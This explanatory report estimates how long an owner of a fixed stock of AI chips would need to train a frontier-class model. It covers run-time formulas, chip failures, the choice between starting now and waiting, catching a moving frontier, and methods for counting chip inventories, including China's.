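# Forecasting how long a fixed stock of AI chips would take to produce a frontier-class model

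## What the question means and the basic calculation

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips at once, and the amount of computation used to train a model is one of the better predictors of its capability. Someone who knows how many chips an organisation has, and roughly how much computation a leading model takes, can therefore estimate when the organisation could finish training a comparable model. The estimate is simplest when the organisation will receive no more chips.

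Suppose a company has 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can get no other chips, and wants to train a model as good as the leading ones. If it used every chip only for training, it would need about five and a half months to match the computation behind xAI's Grok 4 (2025) and a week to match that behind OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023). If it also had to serve customers and run experiments, matching Grok 4 could take nearly two years. The company may never produce a leading model if its model has to match the best ones available on the day it finishes.

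### Who asks

Laboratories ask this question for their own planning. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, calls many Chinese and open-model companies "compute-poor". In a single year, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A compute-poor laboratory has to decide whether one large training run is worth committing nearly all its chips for months. A state with a national stock of chips faces much the same choice.

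Analysts of export controls start from chips that somebody else might obtain. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank analysis of Nvidia's H200, estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China would. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. To work out how many months the sales would save a Chinese developer, a policymaker also needs an estimate of one owner's stock, and national totals are a poor substitute. For example, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the chips smuggled to China through 2025 at the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, with a median of 660,000. A forecaster who treated all of them as one project's stock would predict too early a date.

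The third group designs agreements to limit AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals. Four give figures, with outright prohibitions starting at between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. Drafters of such a limit need to know how quickly a party could exceed it after deciding to break the agreement. Arms-control writers call this interval breakout time, and some would base the limits directly on it. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving existing chips in place could make the interval too short. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world decommissioned both its chips and the industry that makes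 them.

### The terms

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is "the total number of operations executed over the training process" (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024), but conventions differ on how much of that process to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting only pre-training, the first and largest stage, because the known statistical relations between compute and performance describe that stage and because regulators would otherwise have to measure again after every later adjustment. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method behind its database of models, counts pre-training and the training of any earlier model that the developer built on, and records fine-tuning (later training on narrower material) in a separate column. Neither convention counts the experiments that precede the final run, which also occupy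 chips.

Owners hold many types of chips, so forecasters convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is a quantity of chips with the same peak speed as one Nvidia H100, which is about 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. Chips run faster, but less accurately, when they store each number in fewer bits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their 8-bit speed, which for an H100 is about twice its 16-bit speed. The H100e count is usually nearly the same in either format, because peak speed generally varies inversely with the number of bits. But converting H100e back to FLOP per second gives a figure about twice as high at 8 bits as at 16.

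A forecaster has to state which peak the utilisation figure refers to. Scher and colleagues write that a run of 10^22 FLOP on 16 H100s would take around one week. That is correct if the chips run at half their 8-bit peak, which is also the assumption behind their cost estimates. At 35% of the 16-bit peak, the same run takes three weeks. Both assumptions are defensible, and IFP reports that leading laboratories now commonly use 8-bit formats.

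Utilisation is the share of peak speed that becomes useful training computation while the chips run. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs spread over many chips. The final-run share is the part of the stock that the owner assigns to the final training run. The rest runs experiments, serves users or sits idle. A chip that serves users all day does not count towards the final-run share, even if it is fully busy.

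Run time is the duration of the final training run alone. Time to model is what most people mean when they ask the question. It also includes the time needed to install and connect the chips, prepare for the run, and do the later training and testing that turn the result into a finished model. Much confusion comes from quoting a run time as a time to model.

### The basic division

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of past models by multiplying chip-time, peak speed and utilisation. OpenAI reported, for instance, that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. At 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second, 30% utilisation and 86,400 seconds a day, that makes 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The forecaster turns the same relation round, taking the compute as given and solving for the time:

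**run time = required FLOP / (chips × peak speed × utilisation × final-run share)**

The company with 100,000 H100e has a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation the chips deliver 3.5 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second, or about 3.0 × 10^24 a day. If the whole stock works on the final run, a model that requires 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 165 days. At the same rate the company would pass the lowest of the proposed treaty prohibitions, 10^24 FLOP, in eight hours and the highest, 10^27, in eleven months.

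The figure of 5 × 10^26 is the estimate for Grok 4. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's public forecasting question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), it was the largest in Epoch AI's records when the question opened in September 2025. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run a year later, but developers often don't publish such figures, and there have very probably been larger runs since. This report uses the number as a fixed past standard, not as a measure of today's best models.

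A second estimate for the same model gives a much shorter time than 165 days. Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4 at 246 million H100-hours, which is 102 days on 100,000 H100s. If this estimate and the estimate of total training compute are both right, each chip averaged about 5.6 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or 56% of its 16-bit peak (28% of its 8-bit peak). Perhaps xAI did part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the estimates may be off. Epoch AI warns that both rest largely on company statements that are often vague. Even with the compute estimate fixed, the typical range of utilisation gives times from 116 days at 50% to 193 days at 30%.

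The share of the stock used for the final run can matter more than either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between serving users and research and development, and that in 2024 most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than final runs. An owner who divided computing the same way would have less than a quarter of the stock for the final run. With exactly a quarter, the run would take 661 days instead of 165.

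These calculations assume a fixed stock, but leading laboratories keep adding chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a quadrupling each year. Let A be the FLOP that the chips held on the first day would deliver in a year. A fixed stock delivers A × t FLOP in t years. A stock that grows smoothly by a factor of g each year delivers A × (g^t − 1) / ln g, provided every new chip joins the run on arrival. With fourfold annual growth, the company would finish its 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in 128 days instead of 165. For a model that needs ten times as much compute, the fixed stock would take four and a half years and the growing one less than a year and a half. Experience from laboratories with growing supplies is therefore a fair guide to short runs on a fixed stock but a bad guide to long ones.

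### Three ways to set the bar

The numerator depends on what counts as a frontier-class model. The easiest threshold to use is the training compute of a named past model. Epoch AI has published estimates for several, and the example company could match that compute in the times below.

| Model that sets the bar | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Run time on 100,000 H100e, whole stock, 35% utilisation |
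|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 13 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 21 days |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 152 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 165 days |

Anyone can check the arithmetic for a fixed threshold, but the estimates are imprecise. Even the highest confidence label in Epoch AI's database allows for a factor of three in either direction, which would turn 165 days into anything from 55 to 496. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, while Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size each month. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

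A capability score comes closer to what most people care about. The forecaster picks a score on a single test, or on a combined scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number, and estimates when the owner could reach it. As methods improve, the compute needed to reach a given score falls by about a factor of three each year, on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. An owner who starts a year from now with access to the new methods would need only about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP to match Grok 4's abilities, which would take 55 days instead of 165.

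The requirement is hard to know beforehand. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Estimating a model's training compute from its known score is also rough. When Epoch AI tested this on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

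The third bar is the frontier on the day the owner finishes, and it gives the latest date of the three. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. If the frontier starts at F, the owner needs a number of years t for which A × t is at least F × 5^t. The left side grows linearly and the right side exponentially, so there may be no such t. An owner with 100,000 H100e never catches a frontier that starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The owner comes closest after about seven and a half months, with half the frontier's compute at that time, and then falls further behind. Matching the frontier even once would take roughly 200,000 H100e (170,000 to 220,000 over Epoch's interval). With exactly 200,000, the run would last about 195 days, compared with 83 for the fixed bar.

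If "frontier-class" means matching the leading developers' current models, better training methods do not help the owner of a fixed stock of chips catch up, because the leaders use them too. A pause that also stopped the leaders would help, because the bar would stop moving. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about a stock of chips can therefore publish dates years apart if one uses a fixed bar and the other a moving one.

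### What the division leaves out

The 165 days start once every chip is running. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, and notes that owners may need more time to bring them online. During that time, the stock delivers only part of its full daily output, or none.

Chips also fail and wear out. Epoch AI reasonably makes no explicit deduction for retired chips in its totals, because new purchases far exceed the losses. But a fixed stock is not replenished, so every chip lost lengthens the run, and the effect grows with the run's length.

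The final-run share can also change. A company that stops serving its customers frees chips but loses the revenue that pays for them, whereas a government with other funding might accept that trade immediately. Experiments are harder to cut, because a team that skips them may spend five months training a design that does not work.

The formula leaves out staff and data. An owner without people who have managed runs of this size, or without enough good text to train on, will take longer than the calculated run time. That time is not a strict minimum either, because an owner who can train on the outputs of a stronger model, a practice called distillation, may reach the same capability with fewer FLOP than the bar. Epoch AI describes laboratories with little compute that try to compensate through talent and distillation.

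## Theory: gradual start-up, chip losses, and whether to start now or wait

The basic division assumes that every chip starts on the first day, that none breaks, and that training methods don't improve. We can relax each assumption with a little calculus.

Let C be the FLOP the model requires, and R the FLOP the stock would give the final run in a year, after allowing for utilisation and the final-run share. C/R is then the number of years the run would take if all the chips were available from the start and none failed. For the company with 100,000 H100e and a model that requires 5 × 10^26 FLOP, C/R is 0.45 years (165 days) if every chip works on the run and 1.8 years (661 days) if only a quarter do. Growth rates below are continuous, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10, and one that grows fivefold has a rate of ln 5, or about 1.61. The formulas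 for gradual start-up, chip losses and a moving frontier are original to this report, but astronomers worked out the rule for waiting in 1999.

### Chips that start gradually

Suppose the working part of the stock rises in a straight line from nothing to everything over r years. On average half the chips work during the ramp, so by its end they have done R × r/2. From then on they add R a year, and the total after t years is R × (t − r/2). The run ends when this total equals C:

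**T = C/R + r/2**

A six-month ramp adds three months, which turns 165 days into 256. The delay is the same whether the run lasts one year or five.

The formula holds only if the run lasts at least as long as the ramp, which requires C/R to be at least r/2. A smaller job finishes while chips are still coming online, after √(2rC/R) years. Matching GPT-4's compute would take a week with the complete stock running from the start, but about 50 days with a six-month ramp.

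Few real ramps are linear, but for any other shape the delay is the average date at which the chips start work, because each chip contributes for T minus its starting date. If half the stock works from the first day and the other half arrives after six months, the delay is again three months. If no chip can start until the last one is ready, the delay is the full six months. Epoch AI believes that developers can add new chips to a run already under way, with engineering effort.

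### Chips that fail

If chips fail at a constant yearly rate λ and nobody replaces them, a fraction e^(−λt) still works after t years. Adding up what the survivors deliver until time T gives R × (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ. Setting that equal to C and solving for T gives

**T = −(1/λ) × ln(1 − λC/R)**

If λ = 0.1, meaning that roughly one chip in ten is lost each year, a job that would take three years without losses takes about 3.6 years. The 165-day job takes four days longer, and the 661-day job takes 68 days longer. When losses are modest, the extra time is about λ(C/R)²/2, so doubling the length of a job quadruples the extra time.

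The formula has no solution if C/R is 1/λ or more, because the chips would deliver only R/λ in total even if they ran until the last one died. Since 1/λ is the average life of a chip, a stock can never finish a job that would take longer, without chip losses, than the average remaining life of its chips. This limit holds whether or not the failure rate is constant.

The evidence for λ is thin, and most of it counts faults that may not be permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* drew on Meta's record of 54 days of Llama 3 training on 16,384 H100s. Faults in the chips interrupted the run 148 times and faults in their memory 72 times, which comes to about 9% of the chips a year. But a chip that interrupts a run often works again afterwards. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 855 days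 of logs from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 Nvidia chips, and describes many errors that staff clear by resetting a chip or rebooting its machine. So 9% a year is probably too high a rate of permanent loss for fairly new chips.

Temporary failures still lengthen the job. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large system needs 5 to 20% spare capacity to cover them. An owner who has to take the spares from a fixed stock would need 174 to 198 days for the 165-day job, unless the utilisation figure already allows for such stoppages.

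λ is higher for an owner who cannot get repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month on its AI systems, and that many of the failures needed the vendor to fix them. If every failure permanently removed one chip, λ would be between 0.24 and 0.62. The 661-day job would then take 870 days at the lower rate and never finish at the higher one, because the average chip would last only 593 days. The 165-day job would take only 194 days even at the higher rate. Both values of λ are extreme cases, since some failures need no vendor and an owner can repair one machine with parts from another.

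A constant failure rate is doubtful. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, relying partly on an unnamed Google architect. If chips failed at a constant rate and lasted two years on average, Meta would have lost about 1,170 of its 16,384 in those 54 days. It recorded only 220 interruptions from chips and their memory, and not all of those can have been permanent losses. The short lifespan could still be right if chips fail mostly when they are old.

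*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) examines GPU failures on Titan, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs. Titan entered service in 2012. According to the laboratory's summary of the study, Titan's GPUs began failing in 2016 because a resistor on their boards had corroded, and they failed more often where they ran hotter or were used more heavily. A forecaster with a stock of old chips should therefore consider the chips' age and how heavily they have been used, not just apply a failure rate measured on new chips.

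### Starting now or waiting

A fixed stock does not get faster, but training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls at rate g, an owner who waits s years needs only C × e^(−gs). Assume for now that the owner has to choose a method at the start and keep it. The total time is the wait plus the run:

**T = s + (C/R) × e^(−gs)**

Waiting one more day delays the start by a day but shortens the run by g days for each year the run would take. Waiting therefore brings the finish date forward as long as the run would take more than 1/g years. If gC/R is 1 or less, the owner should start at once. Otherwise, the best plan is to wait (1/g) × ln(gC/R) years and then run for 1/g years.

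If methods improve threefold a year, roughly the historical trend, 1/g is 10.9 months. The company should start the 165-day job immediately. For the 661-day job, it should wait 229 days and then train for 332, which would save 100 days. For a three-year job, it should wait 13 months and then train for 11, finishing in about 2.0 years.

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, December 1999) derives the same rule for astronomers buying computers. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, 1/g is 26 months. A calculation that would take 41.2 months on today's machine finishes 3.25 months sooner if the astronomers wait a year and then buy a new one. *Interstellar Travel* (Kennedy, 2006) applies similar reasoning to spacecraft, because faster ships may overtake travellers who leave early.

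In the astronomers' version, the gain comes from buying a better machine. The owner of a fixed stock gains only from better methods, which somebody has to invent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the rate of invention depends on how much compute researchers spend on experiments. If that is right, g would fall once everyone's stock stopped growing, and an isolated owner who left the chips idle while waiting might gain nothing.

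Suppose instead that the owner can adopt each improvement during the run and keep all the earlier progress. Then there is never a reason to wait, and the time is (1/g) × ln(1 + gC/R). The three-year job would take 1.3 years. Real projects fall between these two cases. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained for 296 days according to Epoch AI, and its developers kept changing the design during the run. When they later trained a similar system from scratch with the final design, it took about a fifth of the compute, because much of the first run's early computation had gone into a worse design.

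Waiting also reduces the delays from gradual start-up and chip losses. A ramp that ends before the best starting date adds no delay, because the chips come online while the owner waits. Losses add less delay because the job needs less computation by the time it starts. With λ = 0.1 and threefold progress, the three-year job takes 2.1 years, eight weeks more than without losses, even if idle chips fail as fast as busy ones. If the owner started at once, the same failure rate would add nearly seven months.

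### The limit on run length

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of argument to estimate how long commercial training runs could become. It assumes a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline who wants as much computation as possible. Starting later buys better chips but leaves less time to use them. If performance per dollar grows at rate h, a run that starts L years before the deadline delivers computation proportional to L × e^(−hL), which is greatest when L = 1/h. A developer who trained for longer than this would end up with a worse model than a rival who started later.

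The basic model assumes that progress is smooth and predictable and that the developer buys chips at the start and keeps them throughout. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that hardware improves at a rate of 0.281 a year, doubling every two and a half years, which limits runs to 3.6 years. They then added improvements in methods at a rate of 0.541 a year, based on a 44-fold gain over seven years in work on images. Together, the two rates lower the limit to 1.2 years, their headline figure of 14 to 15 months. Growing budgets are a further reason to wait, and including them lowers the limit to 6.5 months.

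A developer who can add chips during the run does not need to wait for a larger budget, because new money can buy chips as it comes in. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case with all three trends and purchases during the run, and its limit is 10.2 months. In a separate revision, Epoch AI left out budgets and used newer rates for the other two trends, with methods improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. This gave a limit of 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

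| What improves while the developer waits | Combined yearly rate | Longest run worth starting |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware (2022 rate) | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and methods (2022 rates) | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, methods and budget (2022 rates) | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and methods (revised rates) | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| Methods only (revised rate), for a fixed stock | 1.10 | 10.9 months |

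The last row applies to a fixed stock. The owner cannot buy better chips later or spend a growing budget on them, so both terms drop out and only better methods remain. The limit is then 1/g, as in the waiting rule. An owner who cannot buy chips has less reason to wait than a company that can, and should accept somewhat longer runs. The limit is uncertain, because Epoch AI's range for progress in methods, twofold to sixfold a year, puts it anywhere from 17 months down to under seven.

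Epoch AI found that the training time of actual frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, based on 38 language models that were among the five largest when they came out. On that trend, frontier runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Across notable models of all kinds since 2010, it found slower growth of 1.2-fold a year.

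Training times for the largest models in that longer record give some reason to doubt the 2027 date. GPT-3 trained for 15 days in 2020, Google's PaLM for 64 in 2022 and GPT-4 for 95 in 2023. Llama 3.1-405B trained for 89 days in 2024 and Grok 3 for 90 in 2025. Most of the growth came before 2023. If training time grew 1.4-fold a year from Grok 3's 90 days, it would reach the limit in spring 2028.

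*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI researchers and Harvard students, used 95 past runs to test whether developers weigh run length against better hardware. The chips were on average 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. If developers made this trade-off, longer runs in any given year should have used less cost-effective chips. The data show no such pattern, except in 2016, for which there were only four runs. People from EleutherAI, an open research group, added that progress in hardware and methods is too hard to predict for anyone to plan around it.

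This is good evidence that the model misdescribes how developers choose, but much weaker evidence against the limit, because runs can end early for many other reasons. An Epoch AI reply to the critique accepts that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of a late release, but still expects a limit of about a year to hold. The longest run in the critique's data lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, then 5.4 months. The critique's alternative, a soft ceiling of about six months until 2030, has done worse. Epoch AI's later data include runs of 296 days for OpenAI Five and 272 days for DreamerV3, both game-playing systems. The longest language model run it lists is Falcon-180B's, at 180 days.

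The findings about old hardware hardly matter for a fixed stock, since the hardware term has dropped out. The point about unpredictability still applies, because an owner who cannot foresee when better methods will arrive cannot calculate the best day to start. If the method has to stay the same throughout, a forecaster might treat the optimal plan and an immediate start as the two ends of a range, which is 561 to 661 days for the 661-day job. Even the optimal plan includes a 332-day run, longer than any in Epoch AI's record.

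### Catching a moving frontier

The waiting rule applies when the capability target is fixed. If the target rises over time and everyone has access to the same methods, waiting only lets the leaders get further ahead.

Let C now be the training compute of today's frontier model, and let the frontier's compute grow at rate f. After t years the owner has done R × t and the frontier stands at C × e^(ft). The ratio of the first to the second rises until t = 1/f and falls from then on. At its peak it equals R / (e × f × C), where e is 2.718, so the owner can catch up only if

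**R ≥ e × f × C**

At fivefold growth, the stock must be able to complete today's frontier run within 83 days. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that requires roughly 200,000 H100e. The company that needs 165 days could still catch up if its methods were about twice as efficient as the leaders' and stayed that way.

Delays do more harm when the frontier is growing than when the bar is fixed. A six-month ramp sets the owner's schedule back by three months, during which the frontier grows by half, so the threshold tightens from 83 days to 56. Starting late has a similar effect. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, frontier training compute doubles every 5.2 months, so an owner with exactly twice the necessary stock loses the chance to catch up by waiting 5.2 months.

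A developer that keeps falling further behind in compute may not keep falling further behind in capability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer whose training budget never grows with one whose budget grows 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better hardware and methods. The paper compares their models by loss, the average error in predicting text. In the scaling law it uses, each further increase in compute reduces loss by less, so the gap between the two developers widens at first and then narrows. With the paper's figures, the gap is widest about 3.3 years after the two had equal budgets. A fixed stock of chips doesn't improve, and removing the smaller developer's hardware improvements moves the peak to about 3.8 years. With an older scaling law, the paper's own version, in which the smaller developer's hardware does improve,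 peaks only after about ten years.

Gundlach and colleagues' evidence from real models is mixed. Cheap models have been closing in on the best ones, but among models of a fixed size the gap appears to be constant or growing. They are also unsure that the argument holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate, since these models no longer just approximate a fixed body of human text. Their result matters most if the bar for a frontier-class model allows some shortfall in capability. An owner who never matches the frontier's compute might still get within that margin, though probably only after several years.

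## Inventory evidence: how a stock of chips is counted

The formulas above require the size of the stock, but few owners publish how many chips they have, so analysts estimate the number in two ways. A top-down estimate starts with the number of chips that manufacturers made or sold and divides them among the buyers. A bottom-up estimate adds up the chips in an owner's data centres, using company disclosures, power permits or satellite images to estimate how many each one holds.

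### Counting down from sales

Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database explains how to estimate chip sales from revenue. Between February 2022 and October 2025, Nvidia earned about $264 billion from computing products for data centres. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors. It attributes about $126 billion to the Hopper generation, made up of the H100 and its successor, the H200. At an average price of about $30,000, that comes to 4.2 million chips. The full model, in which prices vary from year to year, gives 4.3 million.

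The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had sold 4 million Hoppers outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, $126 billion would have bought 5 million. He also said that Nvidia had sold 3 million Blackwells, the next generation, while Epoch AI had estimated 2.54 million. The Epoch AI model's total for both generations is within 3% of Nvidia's, but it includes too few Blackwells. Since each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, the model's total is about 7% too low when measured in H100e.

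The close match on Hoppers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI's analysts adjusted their price assumptions in response to Nvidia's own figure. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the sales data, they found a bug that had set prices too high. Fixing it pushed their count above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions, and the total hardly changed overall.

The next step is to work out who bought the chips. About half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership takes each company's share from financial analysts and adjusts it to fit other evidence. Analysts estimate that Microsoft accounts for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, or about 21% of its data-centre revenue, and that Meta accounted for about 11% of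 data-centre revenue in 2024. Keeping Meta's share at 11% in 2025 would have implied that Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of Meta's investment during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. Hyperscalers also pay an estimated 5 to 10% less per chip than other buyers, which adds 3 to 6% to their chip counts.

Google relies mainly on its own chips, called TPUs, which it buys from the chip designer Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements about its AI revenue, and the price per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs (Monte Carlo simulation) and reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives almost 4 million H100e for Google's TPUs, with a range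 of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them rather than the company that uses them. OpenAI therefore owns almost no chips in these data, although it used 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Google's total is much larger than its AI laboratory's stock because Google also rents chips to customers and uses them for search and advertising. A forecaster should count rented chips as part of a fixed stock only if the owner is unlikely to withdraw them.

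### Counting up from data centres

CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, discloses enough about its data centres for a bottom-up estimate of power per chip. At the end of 2023 it had 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts (MW) of power capacity. A year later it had 250,000 chips and 360 MW. Dividing the added capacity by the added chips gives 1,472 watts per chip, which Epoch AI takes as the power needed to run one H100 along with its share of the server and other equipment.

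In 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, which grew by 490 MW. To convert this to chips, Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought chip models in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China, a few weeks or months before installing them. It allowed 2,080 to 2,258 watts for each Blackwell. The result was about 247,000 new chips and an installed total of 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000. Chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed brought the total to 852,000, with an interval of 811,000 to 866,000. (The published text adds 79,000 chips at this step, but the totals work only if that number is in H100e.)

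These intervals are probably too narrow. As a check, Epoch AI applied the ratio of chips to power from another large data centre, which gave 734,000 H100e installed, only 6% below its main estimate but outside the interval. The simulation also doesn't test the assumption that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as everyone else. If CoreWeave had bought only H100s in 2025, the same 490 MW would have added 333,000 H100e instead of about 530,000.

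Other sites require more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia partly from satellite images. Its analysts count a building as operating once the structure is complete and coloured smears in the images show that the cooling fans are turning. They use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the building can use, and from that how many chips it could hold. They then multiply by 76%, the reported share of server racks in the area that are occupied. By August 2026, three buildings were operating with an estimated 170 MW and 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI gives no interval for this estimate.

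A bottom-up count leaves out sites that nobody has found, and it usually includes chips only once they are running. Top-down counts include chips earlier, sometimes when Nvidia has delivered them to a server maker but the final owner has not yet received them. If the stock estimate covers only working chips, adding the full installation delay to the forecast would count part of that delay twice.

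### Converting different chips to H100e

To convert a mixed stock to H100e, analysts multiply the number of each kind of chip by its peak speed and divide by the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, has a 16-bit peak of 752 × 10^12 FLOP per second, compared with 989 × 10^12 for the H100, so each 910C counts as 0.76 H100e and 100,000 count as 76,000. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 910Cs would take 217 days to complete a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run, compared with 165 days for 100,000 H100s.

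The 910C may be slower in practice. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that it reached about 60% of the H100's performance in tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If that means 60% of what an H100 achieves in real use, the 100,000 chips count as only 60,000 H100e, and the run would take 276 days. Blablová and Rahman instead take it to mean 60% of the H100's peak. H100s reach only 70 to 75% of that peak in tests, so on this reading a 910C would do about 0.8 times the work of an H100, and the conversion by peak speed would be roughly right.

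A chip that performs well alone may not perform as well in a cluster of thousands, where performance also depends on the connections between chips. Huawei's network for linking 910Cs has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, and developers complain that Huawei's software is unstable and poorly documented. The conversion to H100e accounts for neither problem. It also counts Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections, as one full H100e.

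A chip's memory speed can matter more than its arithmetic speed. The H20, another Nvidia chip designed for China, counts as only 0.15 H100e, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that it is arguably better than an H100 at serving users because it moves data from memory quickly. This matters less in a training forecast, since Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. But some training now requires the model to generate large amounts of text and learn from the results. Generating that text is much the same work as serving users, so an H20 could contribute more than 0.15 H100e to that part of training.

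The choice of number format can also change the performance ratio between two chips. In Epoch AI's comparison, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, with 4-bit numbers, but about five times as fast with 8-bit numbers. The B300 has twice the memory bandwidth. A forecaster should use the format the chips' owner is likely to train in.

### The largest owners

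According to Epoch AI, Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, including its TPUs, or roughly a quarter of the world's total. The five hyperscalers together owned 71%. Epoch AI put xAI's two main data centres at 550,000. It estimated that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first nine months of 2025, or 7 to 8% of Nvidia's sales. On the same basis, Microsoft's 21% share would have been about 1.4 million.

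These numbers go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, half as much as Google's entire TPU stock at the end of 2025, though some of them may not have gone to Google. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the Horinger site at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee owned by SpaceX, which has since acquired xAI. That implies Colossus 2 had about 1.2 million H100e, more than twice what xAI had at all its main sites less than a year earlier. A forecast for a fixed stock therefore needs an estimate of the stock on the date deliveries stop.

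### China

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated China's total by adding up four sources of chips.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
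| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague made a separate estimate from the computation that China's models seem to need, and also got about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten.

The chips rented abroad are the largest and least certain item. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that this delay shouldn't prevent training. That seems right, since the chips in a foreign data centre mostly exchange data with one another. A better reason to leave them out of a fixed stock is that their owners or host governments could cut off access. Without them, the total is about 1.8 million.

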